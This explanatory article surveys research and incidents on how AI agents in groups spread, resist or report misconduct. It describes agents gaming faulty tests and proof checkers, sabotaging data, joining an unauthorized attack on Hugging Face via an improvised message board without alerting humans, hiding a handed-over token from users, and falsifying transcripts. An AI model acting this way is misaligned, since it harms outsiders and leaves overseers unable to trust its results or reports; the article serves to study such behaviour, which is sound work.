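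An agent whose job is to check the others should find it easier to notice sabotage. *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes a small independent experiment with six agents, all running on GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. They shared a workspace and had to simulate three families of random networks, analyse the results and write a report for publication. One agent coordinated, and the other five drew roles at random: an auditor, three simulation leads and an analyst. An agent called F had refused direct requests to commit fraud, so the experimenter tricked it into sabotage. In six of the eleven runs, F had a private briefing that presented five distortions of the data and the report as mandatory scientific standards, so it may have believed that it was defending good science. The other five runs were controls.

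The other agents noticed and began by objecting. In one run where F was a simulation lead, the auditor read F's code and found the distortion before F produced any results. The coordinator ordered F six times to correct it, F refused, and the analyst left F's data out. The team submitted an incomplete study. In another run, the coordinator wrote a script to undo F's changes, F wrote one to alter the other agents' output, and both kept refining their code to defeat each other's.

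When F was the analyst, the auditor noticed that F was dividing every measurement by the logarithm of the network's size and complained that F had not documented this. F added the documentation and kept dividing. The auditor checked that the altered numbers were consistent with one another and approved them. It had all the evidence it needed, but it treated a question of scientific validity as one of documentation. In the run where F was the auditor, it put its distortions into the simulation code at least six times. Its teammates noticed and reversed the changes, but the final data were still F's version.

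Eleven runs with one small model on one task cannot establish how often any of this happens, and the comparison between F's roles uses only a handful of runs. The experimenter also suspects that the auditor's interest in documentation came from its instructions. A more important limitation for the question of noticing is that the team had an auditor. Peers with no duty to inspect each other's code might never have opened it.

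### What one faulty agent costs a team

How much evidence an agent gets that a peer is faulty depends on who sends work to whom. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into teams built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, without telling the others. Performance fell by 23.7 per cent in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next, and by 10.5 per cent in flat teams, where all exchange messages as equals. It fell by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical teams, which the researchers attribute to the agent at the top seeing several versions of the same answer and being able to catch a bad one. Adding an inspector and telling each agent to challenge what it received recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the lost performance in the more vulnerable teams.

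The models are now old, and a newer study ranks the structures differently. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 29,000 trials in which they dropped, delayed or damaged messages between agents. Flat teams still completed 53.0 per cent of their tasks, compared with 3.3 per cent for sequential teams and 3.2 per cent for hierarchical ones. A damaged message differs from a bad peer but can leave the receiver in the same position. If the message is well formed but lacks the crucial evidence, a checker cannot detect the problem. Among failures with full detection records, 20.7 per cent gave no immediate sign of a fault, and this rose to 76.2 per cent when only part of a message had arrived.

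The two rankings can be reconciled because, in both studies, the team withstood the fault when an agent had a second source. In the older study, the agent at the top of the hierarchy had several answers to compare. In the newer one, flat teams gained most of their advantage at the last handover, where the final checker could get the evidence by another route. Having a second source mattered more than the choice of model. Switching to a flat structure rescued between 19.3 and 27.0 per cent of failed tasks, while switching models rescued at most 4.5 per cent.

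Extra links between agents also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) uses a model in which an error spreads at first if βρ(A) > δ, where β is the rate at which agents adopt a neighbour's error, δ is the rate at which they drop it, and ρ(A) is a number that grows as links are added. Agents that check what they receive lower β or raise δ, so a densely connected team has to be better at noticing errors than a sparse one to contain the same error.

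A second source helps only if the agent that receives it takes it into account. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) traces lost information to agents that merge work from several branches, because they tend to discard a requirement that only a minority branch has passed on. An agent can discard an honest warning from a single peer in the same way, even when it needs that warning.

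## Joining in: how one agent's rule-breaking spreads

An agent that notices a peer breaking a rule may object, ignore it, or join in. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed how so many came to join. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and recorded reasoning.

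### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel on ExploitGym, a set of test tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw offers no way in. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another.

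Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to send over 70,000 messages and files. Many wanted a general way to pass tasks they had not solved, so they tried to find out how the automated scorer worked. On 11 July, hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face for clues.

Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90 per cent of them joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part before one agent confirmed that the attack could get results, and the share rose quickly afterwards.

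These 533 agents were far from typical. Only a small fraction of the agents OpenAI launched ever reached the board. Those that did had usually been looking for a way to cheat, and the 533 had then spent hours in a group devoted to cheating. The figure is good evidence that agents already cheating together will readily go further, but we can't reliably infer from it how many ordinary agents would join an attack.

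### Why they joined, and why nobody told a person

The investigators had a language model classify why 100 agents joined in during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. The model counted 97 agents that wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 that wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 that had an assignment from another agent or were taking a share of the work, and 21 that wanted to help their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check this classification carefully.

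By this count, most agents joined mainly to get a passing score. But agents on the board also helped each other a great deal. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some handed over their notes when their run was about to end. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, although agents could have used the board's research without contributing to it. Perhaps an agent with an impossible task has little else to work on.

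The agents often recognized that they were doing something outside their task. One noted that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Such doubts rarely changed what an agent did. One agent concluded that a peer's activity was malicious and stayed out of the attack entirely. Another chose not to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using access it had no right to.

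A search of all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting people to what was happening, and none that tried. Some thought reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to reach a person and did not look for one. A few raised the problem on the message board instead, treating the group as the proper authority.

### Rules among the rule-breakers

The agents soon had rules of their own. An agent could post HOLD or STOP to keep others away from a shared resource, post VETO to block a proposed step, or name itself the owner of something. Some agents observed these rules even when it slowed them down. One saw that many others were ignoring a hold and decided to keep respecting it.

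In one team, only agent B was supposed to write to a shared store. A file the team needed disappeared from it, and B did not answer. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how a teammate had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. B later thanked D for taking over.

Other agents were less careful. One gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a high-stakes proposal and went ahead when no veto came. Another found that someone had changed its files despite its hold. It was plainly frustrated, suspected that whoever did it was reckless or malicious, and decided to undo the change and post a veto. One agent mistakenly posted under a peer's name, and another worried about deliberate impersonation. At least 19 agents then adopted digital signatures to prove who they were.

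An agent that enforced a hold was colluding, because the hold served a project that broke OpenAI's rules and harmed an outsider. The group, though, saw the agent that ignored the hold as the disruptor. The same conventions could also restrain the group. One agent considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and it first asked the board for consent. A peer vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past a safeguard, and that single message was enough to stop the first agent. Wijk and colleagues describe no such veto of the attack itself.

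### Pressure to sacrifice one's own task

Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that carried them out. Recruiters looked for agents whose runs were nearly over and tried to persuade them to volunteer. Many agents believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, because they had already seen their answer by a forbidden route. (They were mistaken, since OpenAI had not set up any such check.)

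An agent called KAM1196A agreed to one of these experiments and then tried to put it off for two hours. A peer urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. KAM1196A was reluctant to throw away the rest of its run but decided that fairness required it to go ahead. The investigators could not confirm that it did. Another agent still had a very large budget and worried that it would forfeit its chance, but it eventually agreed after others told it to "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW".

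Agents could also back out. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment prepared one for the end of its run, but decided that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit to the others and cancelled it minutes before submitting. The investigators report no punishment for this or any other refusal. The recruiters relied on argument, and it probably helped that their targets thought their own tasks were lost.

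### How far the evidence goes

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model, and the investigators cannot rule out that the model misled them. The rest ran on an internal OpenAI model that the investigators could not question. They estimate that they had records of slightly over 90 per cent of the activity on the board, and they found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than any account of the agents' motives.

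The peers' influence is even harder to judge. Nobody ran the same agents on the same impossible tasks without a message board, so the incident cannot show how many would have attacked Hugging Face on their own.

### Vaid's experiments

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides comparisons of this kind for a much smaller offence, reward hacking, which means passing an automated check without doing the work the check is supposed to measure. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session that submitted work as one agent, and fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The agents ran on six commercial models, but about four-fifths used the same one, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

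Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit them, and told agents to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task. Making the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating. Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time.

Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents that worked over three rounds. Before submitting, each agent could open a record of what its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. One of those tests was faulty, so the software accepted cheats and rejected correct solutions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

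This contrast may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat. The agents in these teams produced the first cheats themselves, and some problems may tempt agents more than others. If so, the agents that saw a cheat were mostly working on the more tempting problems. Vaid avoided this difficulty in other experiments by planting the cheats, and the effect was still very large. One planted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent with gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent with gpt-4.1, and from 17 to 58 per cent with gpt-5.6-terra.

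In teams, 44 per cent of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated even with no cheat in the record, but few did so alone. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. The table compares the effect of that sentence with the effect of seeing a cheat. All the agents in the table used gpt-5.6-luna, but the rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

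| What the agent had seen | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Neither a cheat nor the sentence about acceptance | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Only the sentence about acceptance | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat, without a label or the sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", with the sentence | 81 of 84 (96%) |

Either a bad example or a sign of approval is enough on its own to make cheating common among agents.

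### Rejections and warnings

Rejecting a cheat stops only some agents from copying it. In one experiment, Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalized. This lowered the rate of cheating from 96 to 68 per cent. So about two-thirds of agents cheated after reading that a teammate had been penalized for the same thing, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to deter agents by punishing one of them. (The line was only text, and the agents had no evidence that they would be penalized themselves.)

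In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and decided whether to accept it, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. Another 172 agents then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", and 59 of them (34 per cent) cheated themselves. This was about half the rate among agents that saw a cheat with no label, but still several times the rate among agents working alone.

A warning from an honest teammate can work much better if it comes early enough. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, a team chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. When one of six teammates cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite the warning. Vaid suggests that this helps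 explain why agents that reported a cheat in a Google DeepMind research swarm could not stop it from spreading.

Where the warning appears also matters. When an honest agent left a note in the record explaining why it had stopped work, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without the note. Agents may read a chat message as addressed to them and a note in the record as part of someone else's submission, but the experiments do not settle this.

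### From one agent to a network

Vaid tested how far one agent's cheating would spread in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem over five rounds and saw its six neighbours' unlabelled submissions from the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that cheated every time and 64 that submitted correct code. On the first problem, 11 per cent of the other agents cheated in the round after the planted agent first cheated, and 30 per cent cheated three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, 12 per cent cheated in that later round.

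Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one, as one would expect if cheating passes from neighbour to neighbour. But most of the initial 11 per cent probably cheated for another reason, because the planted cheater had only six neighbours among the 191 agents that were free to choose, or about 3 per cent. Vaid found a likely reason in a separate experiment, where 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did with an empty record. Agents can learn from their teammates' honest failures that the permitted approach does not work.

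All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem that Vaid gave the networks. How far a cheat spreads may therefore depend heavily on the task.

Agents also carried cheating over to new work, but mainly within a single conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 per cent of agents cheated on the next, even though that problem's record was empty. The rate was 32 per cent for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were closer, at 39 and 32 per cent. Replacing an agent that has seen a cheat may therefore undo much of the harm, as long as the new agent does not come across the cheat itself.

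### Models that do not copy

Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test all 84 times, so an inability to cheat is unlikely to be why it refrained.

Not all Claude models resist bad examples. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models until they cheated on coding tasks, then gave those models' code to other agents as reference material. After seeing ten examples of one kind of cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85 per cent of its submissions and Claude Opus 5 in 17 per cent, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. Many weaker models also cheated at rates near zero, but Hu and colleagues point out that a low rate can mean that a model failed to understand or reproduce the cheat.

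How easily a cheat spread also depended on what it looked like. The rate for Opus 4.7 was 85 per cent with a cheat that looked like ordinary testing equipment, which a programmer might reasonably reuse, and 19 per cent with one that looked unrelated to the task.

### Why rule-breaking spreads

In other experiments, pairs of agents agreed to break a rule together. The agents in Vaid's experiments followed a bad example without needing such an agreement, so something else must explain their behavior.

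The simplest explanation is imitation. Every correct solution failed, and agents saw a teammate's cheat work. When Vaid presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate, so most of the effect has little to do with loyalty or group pressure. The agents all wrote their own code, so they copied the idea of the cheat rather than its text. Imitation also explains why a cheat continues to spread after it is rejected, since agents have still seen it demonstrated.

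An agent may also infer that the rule does not really apply, or that nobody enforces it. Only an agent with the first belief thinks it is behaving properly. Vaid favours the first explanation and describes the accepted label as a kind of permission. In their written reasoning, agents often cited the acceptance as their reason for cheating. Vaid also looked in a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, for the internal pattern that appears when someone tells the model that cheating is allowed. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, agents scored 0.49 when they saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 when they saw the same cheat without labels. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference is only suggestive.

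The experiments with labels are better evidence, and they support part of this explanation. Approval makes cheating more common, with or without an example to follow. But the explanation is incomplete, because 64 per cent of agents follow an unlabelled example and 34 per cent cheat after a strict reviewer has rejected such an example. It also doesn't fit very well with the Hugging Face incident, where agents often recognized that they were acting outside their task and carried on.

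An agent may join in breaking a rule because it infers something from a change in its peers' behaviour. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes a test in which the security firm Check Point asked an agent to write a report and put a file it needed in a forbidden folder. The agent had ten scripted teammates. When they argued for opening the folder, the agent broke the rule less often, in 9 to 17 per cent of runs instead of 33. When teammates first promised to obey and then reported that they had opened it, violations rose from 44 per cent with no reversals to 98 per cent with eight. Laurmaa suggests that a reversal looks like new information, while an argument is easy to recognize as pressure. Check Point sells products for controlling agents and tested one unnamed model in a scenario it had tuned to leave the agent undecided, so the direction of the effect is more credible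 than its size.

In over 400 violations after a reversal, the agent never mentioned a teammate as a reason. Investigators who rely on an agent's stated reasons may therefore underestimate its peers' influence. The same caution applies to the 21 in 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack partly to help others.

Training to collaborate could also make agents join in. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained its agents to work with other agents in certain cases, and that they may have taken requests on the board as instructions. The investigators did not examine this possibility. It would explain why agents accepted assignments from strangers and gave up their own runs when a peer insisted, but it explains the laboratory results less well. In Vaid's experiments, a chat message in which the cheater recommended its approach made almost no difference. With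 the message, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 without it. Check Point's agent obeyed the rule more when its teammates asked it to break the rule. A general readiness to do what peers ask would have made it obey less.

Finally, agents may act alike because they want the same thing and face the same obstacle. Most of the agents on the message board ran on one model, many had impossible tasks, and all faced the same scorer. Some of the apparent contagion may be similar agents reaching the same conclusion separately, as the agents in Anthropic's experiments did when they chose the same projects. The first agents to cheat had no example on the board to follow. But shared goals cannot explain Vaid's results, because the agents that saw a cheat and those that did not had the same task and the same reason to want it to pass.

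These explanations lead to different remedies. If agents mainly infer that cheating is allowed, a project's owner should make sure the software never accepts a cheat, and should reverse any acceptance quickly and visibly. If they mainly imitate, it would be better to remove the cheat from the shared record. Vaid proposes testing this next, because in every test so far of a rejected cheat, the other agents could still read it.

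## Warning others and reporting the disruptor

An agent that refuses to copy a cheating peer can warn the others or complain to the people in charge. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind describe agents doing both in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026). They had set 100 agents to work on mathematics to see how a large group collaborates. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers did not set out to test whether the agents would cheat.

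### The DeepMind swarm

All the agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions, but tbreak reports that each also had a randomly assigned persona from a field of mathematics. They were to act as peers at a scientific conference and prove 71 conjectures, written in a formal language so that software could check the proofs. The problems ranged from easy exercises to conjectures that nobody has proved.

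An agent could post on a public board, message a peer privately, or read a shared library, where the system added every proof the checker accepted. It could also send bug reports and grievances through a feedback channel. The instructions required genuine proofs. They also included a warning that the system would detect any attempt to bypass the checker and give it no credit (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*).

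The agents had a reason to hurry because the first accepted proof locked a problem permanently, so no other agent could claim it (Kumari, 2026, *Can AI agents police each other?*).

The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta found a flaw in the checker. False proofs that passed the checker went straight into the library, where agents looking for good technique found them and learned to exploit the flaw. Within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34 problems.

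| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the flaw despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it, and in at least some cases warned peers or complained |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on genuine proofs without noticing |

The researchers identified these groups by going through the logs afterwards, according to Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026). Accounts differ on what made an agent a whistleblower. Clark describes all 24 as refusing to cheat and defending the group's integrity, by means such as alerts, boycotts and bug reports. Infobae describes them as refusing to cheat and, in some cases, trying to report the cheats. If Infobae is right, some of the 24 refused to cheat but reported nothing. Any of those that knew about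 the cheating were tolerating it, and the four groups include no separate category for them.

Only 38 agents knew about the flaw. Of these, 14 used it to cheat and 24 refused, so nearly two-thirds complied with the warning in the instructions, though the warning may not be the reason they refused. The Next Web therefore overstates the result when it says the instruction "failed entirely". The headline figure of 14 per cent understates how often agents cheated when they had the chance, because it includes 62 agents that didn't know about the flaw.

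The converts' notes show why they stopped following the instruction. Prover-mu at first feared losing all credit. After seeing its peers' false proofs enter the library without penalty, it wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Prover-nu tried to beat the cheats with honest mathematics but gave up after they claimed its problems first. Prover-zeta recorded an "ethical dilemma", then cheated faster as the supply of problems shrank. Agents in Vaid's experiments also tended to assume that whatever the software accepted was allowed.

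### What the objectors did

Some objectors began by auditing their peers' work. Prover-beta found the trick in the library just after losing a difficult problem. Prover-rho built its own test file and confirmed that a false proof would pass. The test gave it a working cheat and evidence that anybody could reproduce, but it did not submit a false proof.

Both agents warned their peers. Prover-beta wrote privately to three of them: "I am appalled to inform you that we have been swindled!" Prover-rho posted on the public board, where all 99 of its peers could read it. The post called the conference "a sham" and told the others not to use the trick.

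Agents also complained to the organizers. Prover-beta demanded disqualifications in its bug reports. Another agent, prover-phi, asked the organizers to take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. The organizers had the authority to impose sanctions, which the agents could not do themselves.

Prover-beta then began a boycott, writing in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until the organizers restored the integrity of the work. Prover-rho left the simulation altogether. In the public goods game, an agent that stops contributing lowers the free-rider's earnings. But a boycott in DeepMind's swarm did not hurt the cheats and left them with one fewer rival for the remaining problems, so it could work only as a message to the organizers.

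Several agents proposed repairs, such as having the checker verify that a finished proof establishes the original statement. Clark names prover-beta, prover-rho and prover-omicron among them, along with two converts, prover-zeta and prover-iota. These two converts reported the flaw and exploited it in the same run, so a bug report alone is poor evidence that an agent has kept the rules.

The objectors were policing, since they were enforcing a rule set by the organizers. They also didn't each wait for someone else to object, as the volunteer's dilemma suggests they might. But sending a message took little effort, and an agent that objected early may not have known that others would too.

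### Why the cheating continued

The objectors had at most 27 minutes, and less in practice, because agents such as prover-beta discovered the fraud only after losing a problem. Most of the swarm never discovered it, even though there was a public warning and problems, including unproved conjectures, suddenly disappeared. Agents working on a long proof may not have looked at the board or the list.

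Even a warning that every agent read might not have saved the problems. In Vaid's experiments, each agent made its own submission, so each one that heeded a teammate's warning meant one fewer agent cheating. In the swarm, however, all the agents drew on the same 71 problems, so a single cheating agent that ignored the warnings could have kept claiming whatever the others left. Persuading most of the cheating agents would only have slowed the losses, so the objectors needed to stop nearly all of them.

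The feedback channel offered no quicker remedy. The agents understood it to be a line to the organizers, but nobody was watching it during the run, and the researchers read the complaints afterwards. Kumari notes that the agents also could not remove a false proof, block another agent, reopen a problem or impose a penalty.

Paglieri and colleagues call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", in words that tbreak quotes. The first half of this is well supported. The second half is generous to a swarm in which more than a third of the agents that knew of the flaw used it. If every agent had been able to remove files and block its peers, the 14 cheats would have had those powers too, and they could have turned them on the objectors. (Proposals for sanctions that avoid this problem are a subject of their own.)

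The complaints were still useful. Someone who trusted the final tally would have believed that the agents had proved all 71 statements, when 34 of the proofs, nearly half, were worthless. Even if a report comes too late to stop the cheating, the owner can use it to identify which results to throw away.

### What one run can show

The run shows that agents on a current model can object to their peers' cheating without being told to. It is much weaker evidence of how often they do. For 24 out of 100, the usual margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, but that assumes each agent decided independently. These agents read the same board and library and wrote to one another, so several could have objected because of one vivid message, or cheated because they saw one cheat accepted.

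Both tbreak and The Next Web report that the pattern recurred in independent runs, so the objections were probably not a fluke. The proportions of cheats and objectors may still have varied, for example from 5 objectors in one run to 40 in the next.

The split is surprising because copies of one model usually behave alike. Prover-theta and prover-rho ran on the same weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds) and had the same core instructions. They differed only in their personas, the problems they had tried, what they had read, and chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro both cheated and reported cheating within half an hour, and small differences in each agent's situation seem to have decided which it did. The episode therefore doesn't show that the model generally does either.

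### Why the agents objected

The simplest explanation is that the objectors cared about the rules or about mathematics. Prover-rho is the clearest example. It had confirmed that the cheat worked and could have used it to claim problems, but it warned its rivals and quit, after which it had nothing more to win. Fear of punishment explains this less well. Under the instructions, dishonest proofs would be rejected, which is a reason not to submit one, but agents were not required to investigate or complain.

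Prover-beta's motive is harder to infer, because it found the cheating after losing a problem. An agent that is losing to cheaters gains if the organizers disqualify them, and prover-phi's demand to reopen the problems would have given every honest agent another chance. But the converts had also lost problems to cheaters, and they responded by cheating. Losing gives an agent a reason to look closely at the winner's proof, but it can't by itself explain why some agents then complained and others copied what they found. Prover-beta's boycott is also hard to explain by a wish to win, unless the agent expected the organizers to respond quickly.

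At least one objector, Prover-phi, suspected a test. It wrote that the organizers had "intentionally injected" the open problems "to test for exploitation and alignment". The Next Web says that Prover-phi guessed correctly, but the same article also says that nobody set out to test for cheating. The agent was right that it was in an experiment but apparently wrong about the purpose. Its motive depends on what it believed, even if the belief was wrong, and an agent that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested might behave differently in ordinary work. Other agents may have had the same suspicion without writing it down.

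Another possible explanation is that the agents were playing the part they were given. The instructions cast each agent as a mathematician at a conference with colleagues, and someone in that position would be indignant about fake proofs and use words like "appalled" and "swindled". If the agents were playing a part, the same model might object less as an anonymous worker in a software pipeline.

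These motives can coexist in one agent, but an experiment could separate some of them. If agents that have already finished their own problems still report a cheat, rivalry is not the reason, because they are no longer competing. Removing the conference and the personas would show how much of the indignation comes from the role.

### Whether open channels made the difference

Hardly any agents on the message board in the Hugging Face incident resisted the attack, and none tried to alert a person. Paglieri and colleagues contrast their swarm with groups that coordinated through hidden channels. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* quotes their view that depriving agents of legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels". They recommend giving agents channels that are attractive, structured and monitored.

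The two groups differed in more than their channels, however.

| Condition | DeepMind swarm | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| How agents entered the group | Researchers put all 100 in it | Agents found the board, usually while looking for a way to cheat |
| What a peer's cheating did to the others | Took away problems that they could have solved | Produced discoveries that could help them pass |
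| Where agents communicated | Official board, private messages and library | Improvised message board |
| How an agent could reach a person | Feedback channel that nobody watched | No obvious route, and agents did not look for one |
| Model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mostly an internal OpenAI model |

Whether agents report a cheating peer may depend most on how the cheating affects them. In DeepMind's swarm, an honest agent lost problems to the cheaters and stood to gain if the organizers stopped them. On the Hugging Face board, an agent stood to benefit from what its peers discovered, and reporting them would have cut off that help. Incentives alone should make reports more common in the swarm, even if both groups had the same reporting channels.

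The two groups are also hard to compare directly because many of DeepMind's 100 agents had no interest in cheating. OpenAI's agents also deferred to the group they had joined. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the line "We should obey collective" from one agent's recorded reasoning. The objectors in DeepMind's swarm instead appealed to the organizers. An official feedback channel may have encouraged this, since it reminded agents that somebody outside the group was in charge, but the conference setting may have encouraged it too.

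"Open" can mean that agents can see one another's work, that the channel is official, or that people are watching. Letting agents see one another's work is evidently not enough to keep a group honest. Agents could also see one another's messages on the Hugging Face board, but this produced little dissent. Clark describes another incident in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki during a web-search task. Anyone on the internet could have read the posts, but the agents still used them to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions.

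The shared library made the objections in the swarm possible, since prover-beta could find the fraud only by reading the accepted proofs stored there. The Next Web infers that cutting off communication would have removed this audit without preventing the cheating. Prover-theta probably would still have cheated, since it found the flaw by itself, but it is doubtful that most of the others would have, since they learned the trick from the library. Only a comparison with a swarm that had no library could show whether the library did more to spread the cheating or to expose it.

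Paglieri and colleagues' advice is better supported than their explanation. Agents that lack a way to communicate have repeatedly improvised one, and a channel that people read is more useful than one they discover after the damage is done. Neither case tested a channel that people read, because nobody was reading the complaints in the swarm either.

### Other evidence on reporting

In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 exposed a cheat without accusing anyone by reporting the faulty test. The owner learns from such a report that the software's approval is worthless, which is most of what the owner needs to know. But pointing out a broken test is easier than naming a teammate, so the result does not establish that the model would report a peer.

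Agents often don't disclose their own misconduct unless asked. The company AE Studio had coding agents guard a secret token while they repaired a faulty service. On a forum the agents could use, other agents offered the solution in exchange for the token. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports that 43 agents handed over the token and only 8 of them told their users without being asked. All 43 admitted it when asked directly. Agents also ran an untrusted script 117 times. They volunteered this in 15 cases and admitted it in 109 when asked.

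An agent may have more reason to avoid reporting itself than reporting a peer. But the gap between 8 and 43 suggests a simple measure that DeepMind's swarm lacked. A project's owner could periodically ask each agent whether it has seen anyone break a rule, so that reports don't depend on an agent's initiative. The answers might still be unreliable when the consequences for the peer are severe. Fortune (2026) describes research suggesting that agents may not assess other agents accurately if a bad review could lead to a shutdown.

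Some reports will also be false. In the AI Village's contest, DeepSeek-V3.2 falsely accused GPT-5, and Tekofsky adds that GPT-5 was apologetic anyway. An agent that apologizes when accused makes a false report look true, and an owner who relied on GPT-5's reaction would have punished the wrong agent.

Accusations can also come from outside the group. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, persistent memory and a shared chat service, and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to make them fail. The failures included agents passing libellous claims to one another. Humans prompted most of what the agents did, so the study is better evidence of how agents handle messages they receive than of whether they volunteer warnings. Still, it shows that a peer's warning may be a false accusation from an outsider, which the peer passed on without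 checking.

Agents and owners who receive a warning need some way to test it. Prover-rho's report came with a method that anyone could run, so the organizers could have confirmed the flaw in minutes without deciding whether to trust the agent that sent it. DeepSeek-V3.2 based its accusation on its own reading of the evidence, and the other agents voted to accept the accusation.

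## Whether language models punish free-riders in games

Agents in DeepMind's swarm could object to a cheat by sending a message, so their objections don't show how much they would have given up to stop it. A public goods game with punishment measures this, because an agent has to spend its own tokens to punish a free-rider it can plainly see.

### The human benchmark

The students in Zurich contributed far more when they could punish one another. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, uses a similar benchmark from later experiments of the same kind. In the final round, people contribute 3.0 of their 20 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it.

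Some people punish generous players, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found in 2008 that it is more common in some societies than in others. Where it is common, punishment does little to discipline free-riders, because players who contribute more may still be punished. One motive is revenge by free-riders against contributors who punished them.

For punishment to work, then, some agents must pay to punish low contributors, and the low contributors must respond by giving more.

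### Small models that punish the wrong peer

Teo ran the game with six sizes of one open model, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion parameters (0.5B) to 32 billion, all small by current standards. The game followed the Zurich rules, except that each token spent on punishment always took three from a peer.

| Model size | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment received per extra token contributed |
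|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

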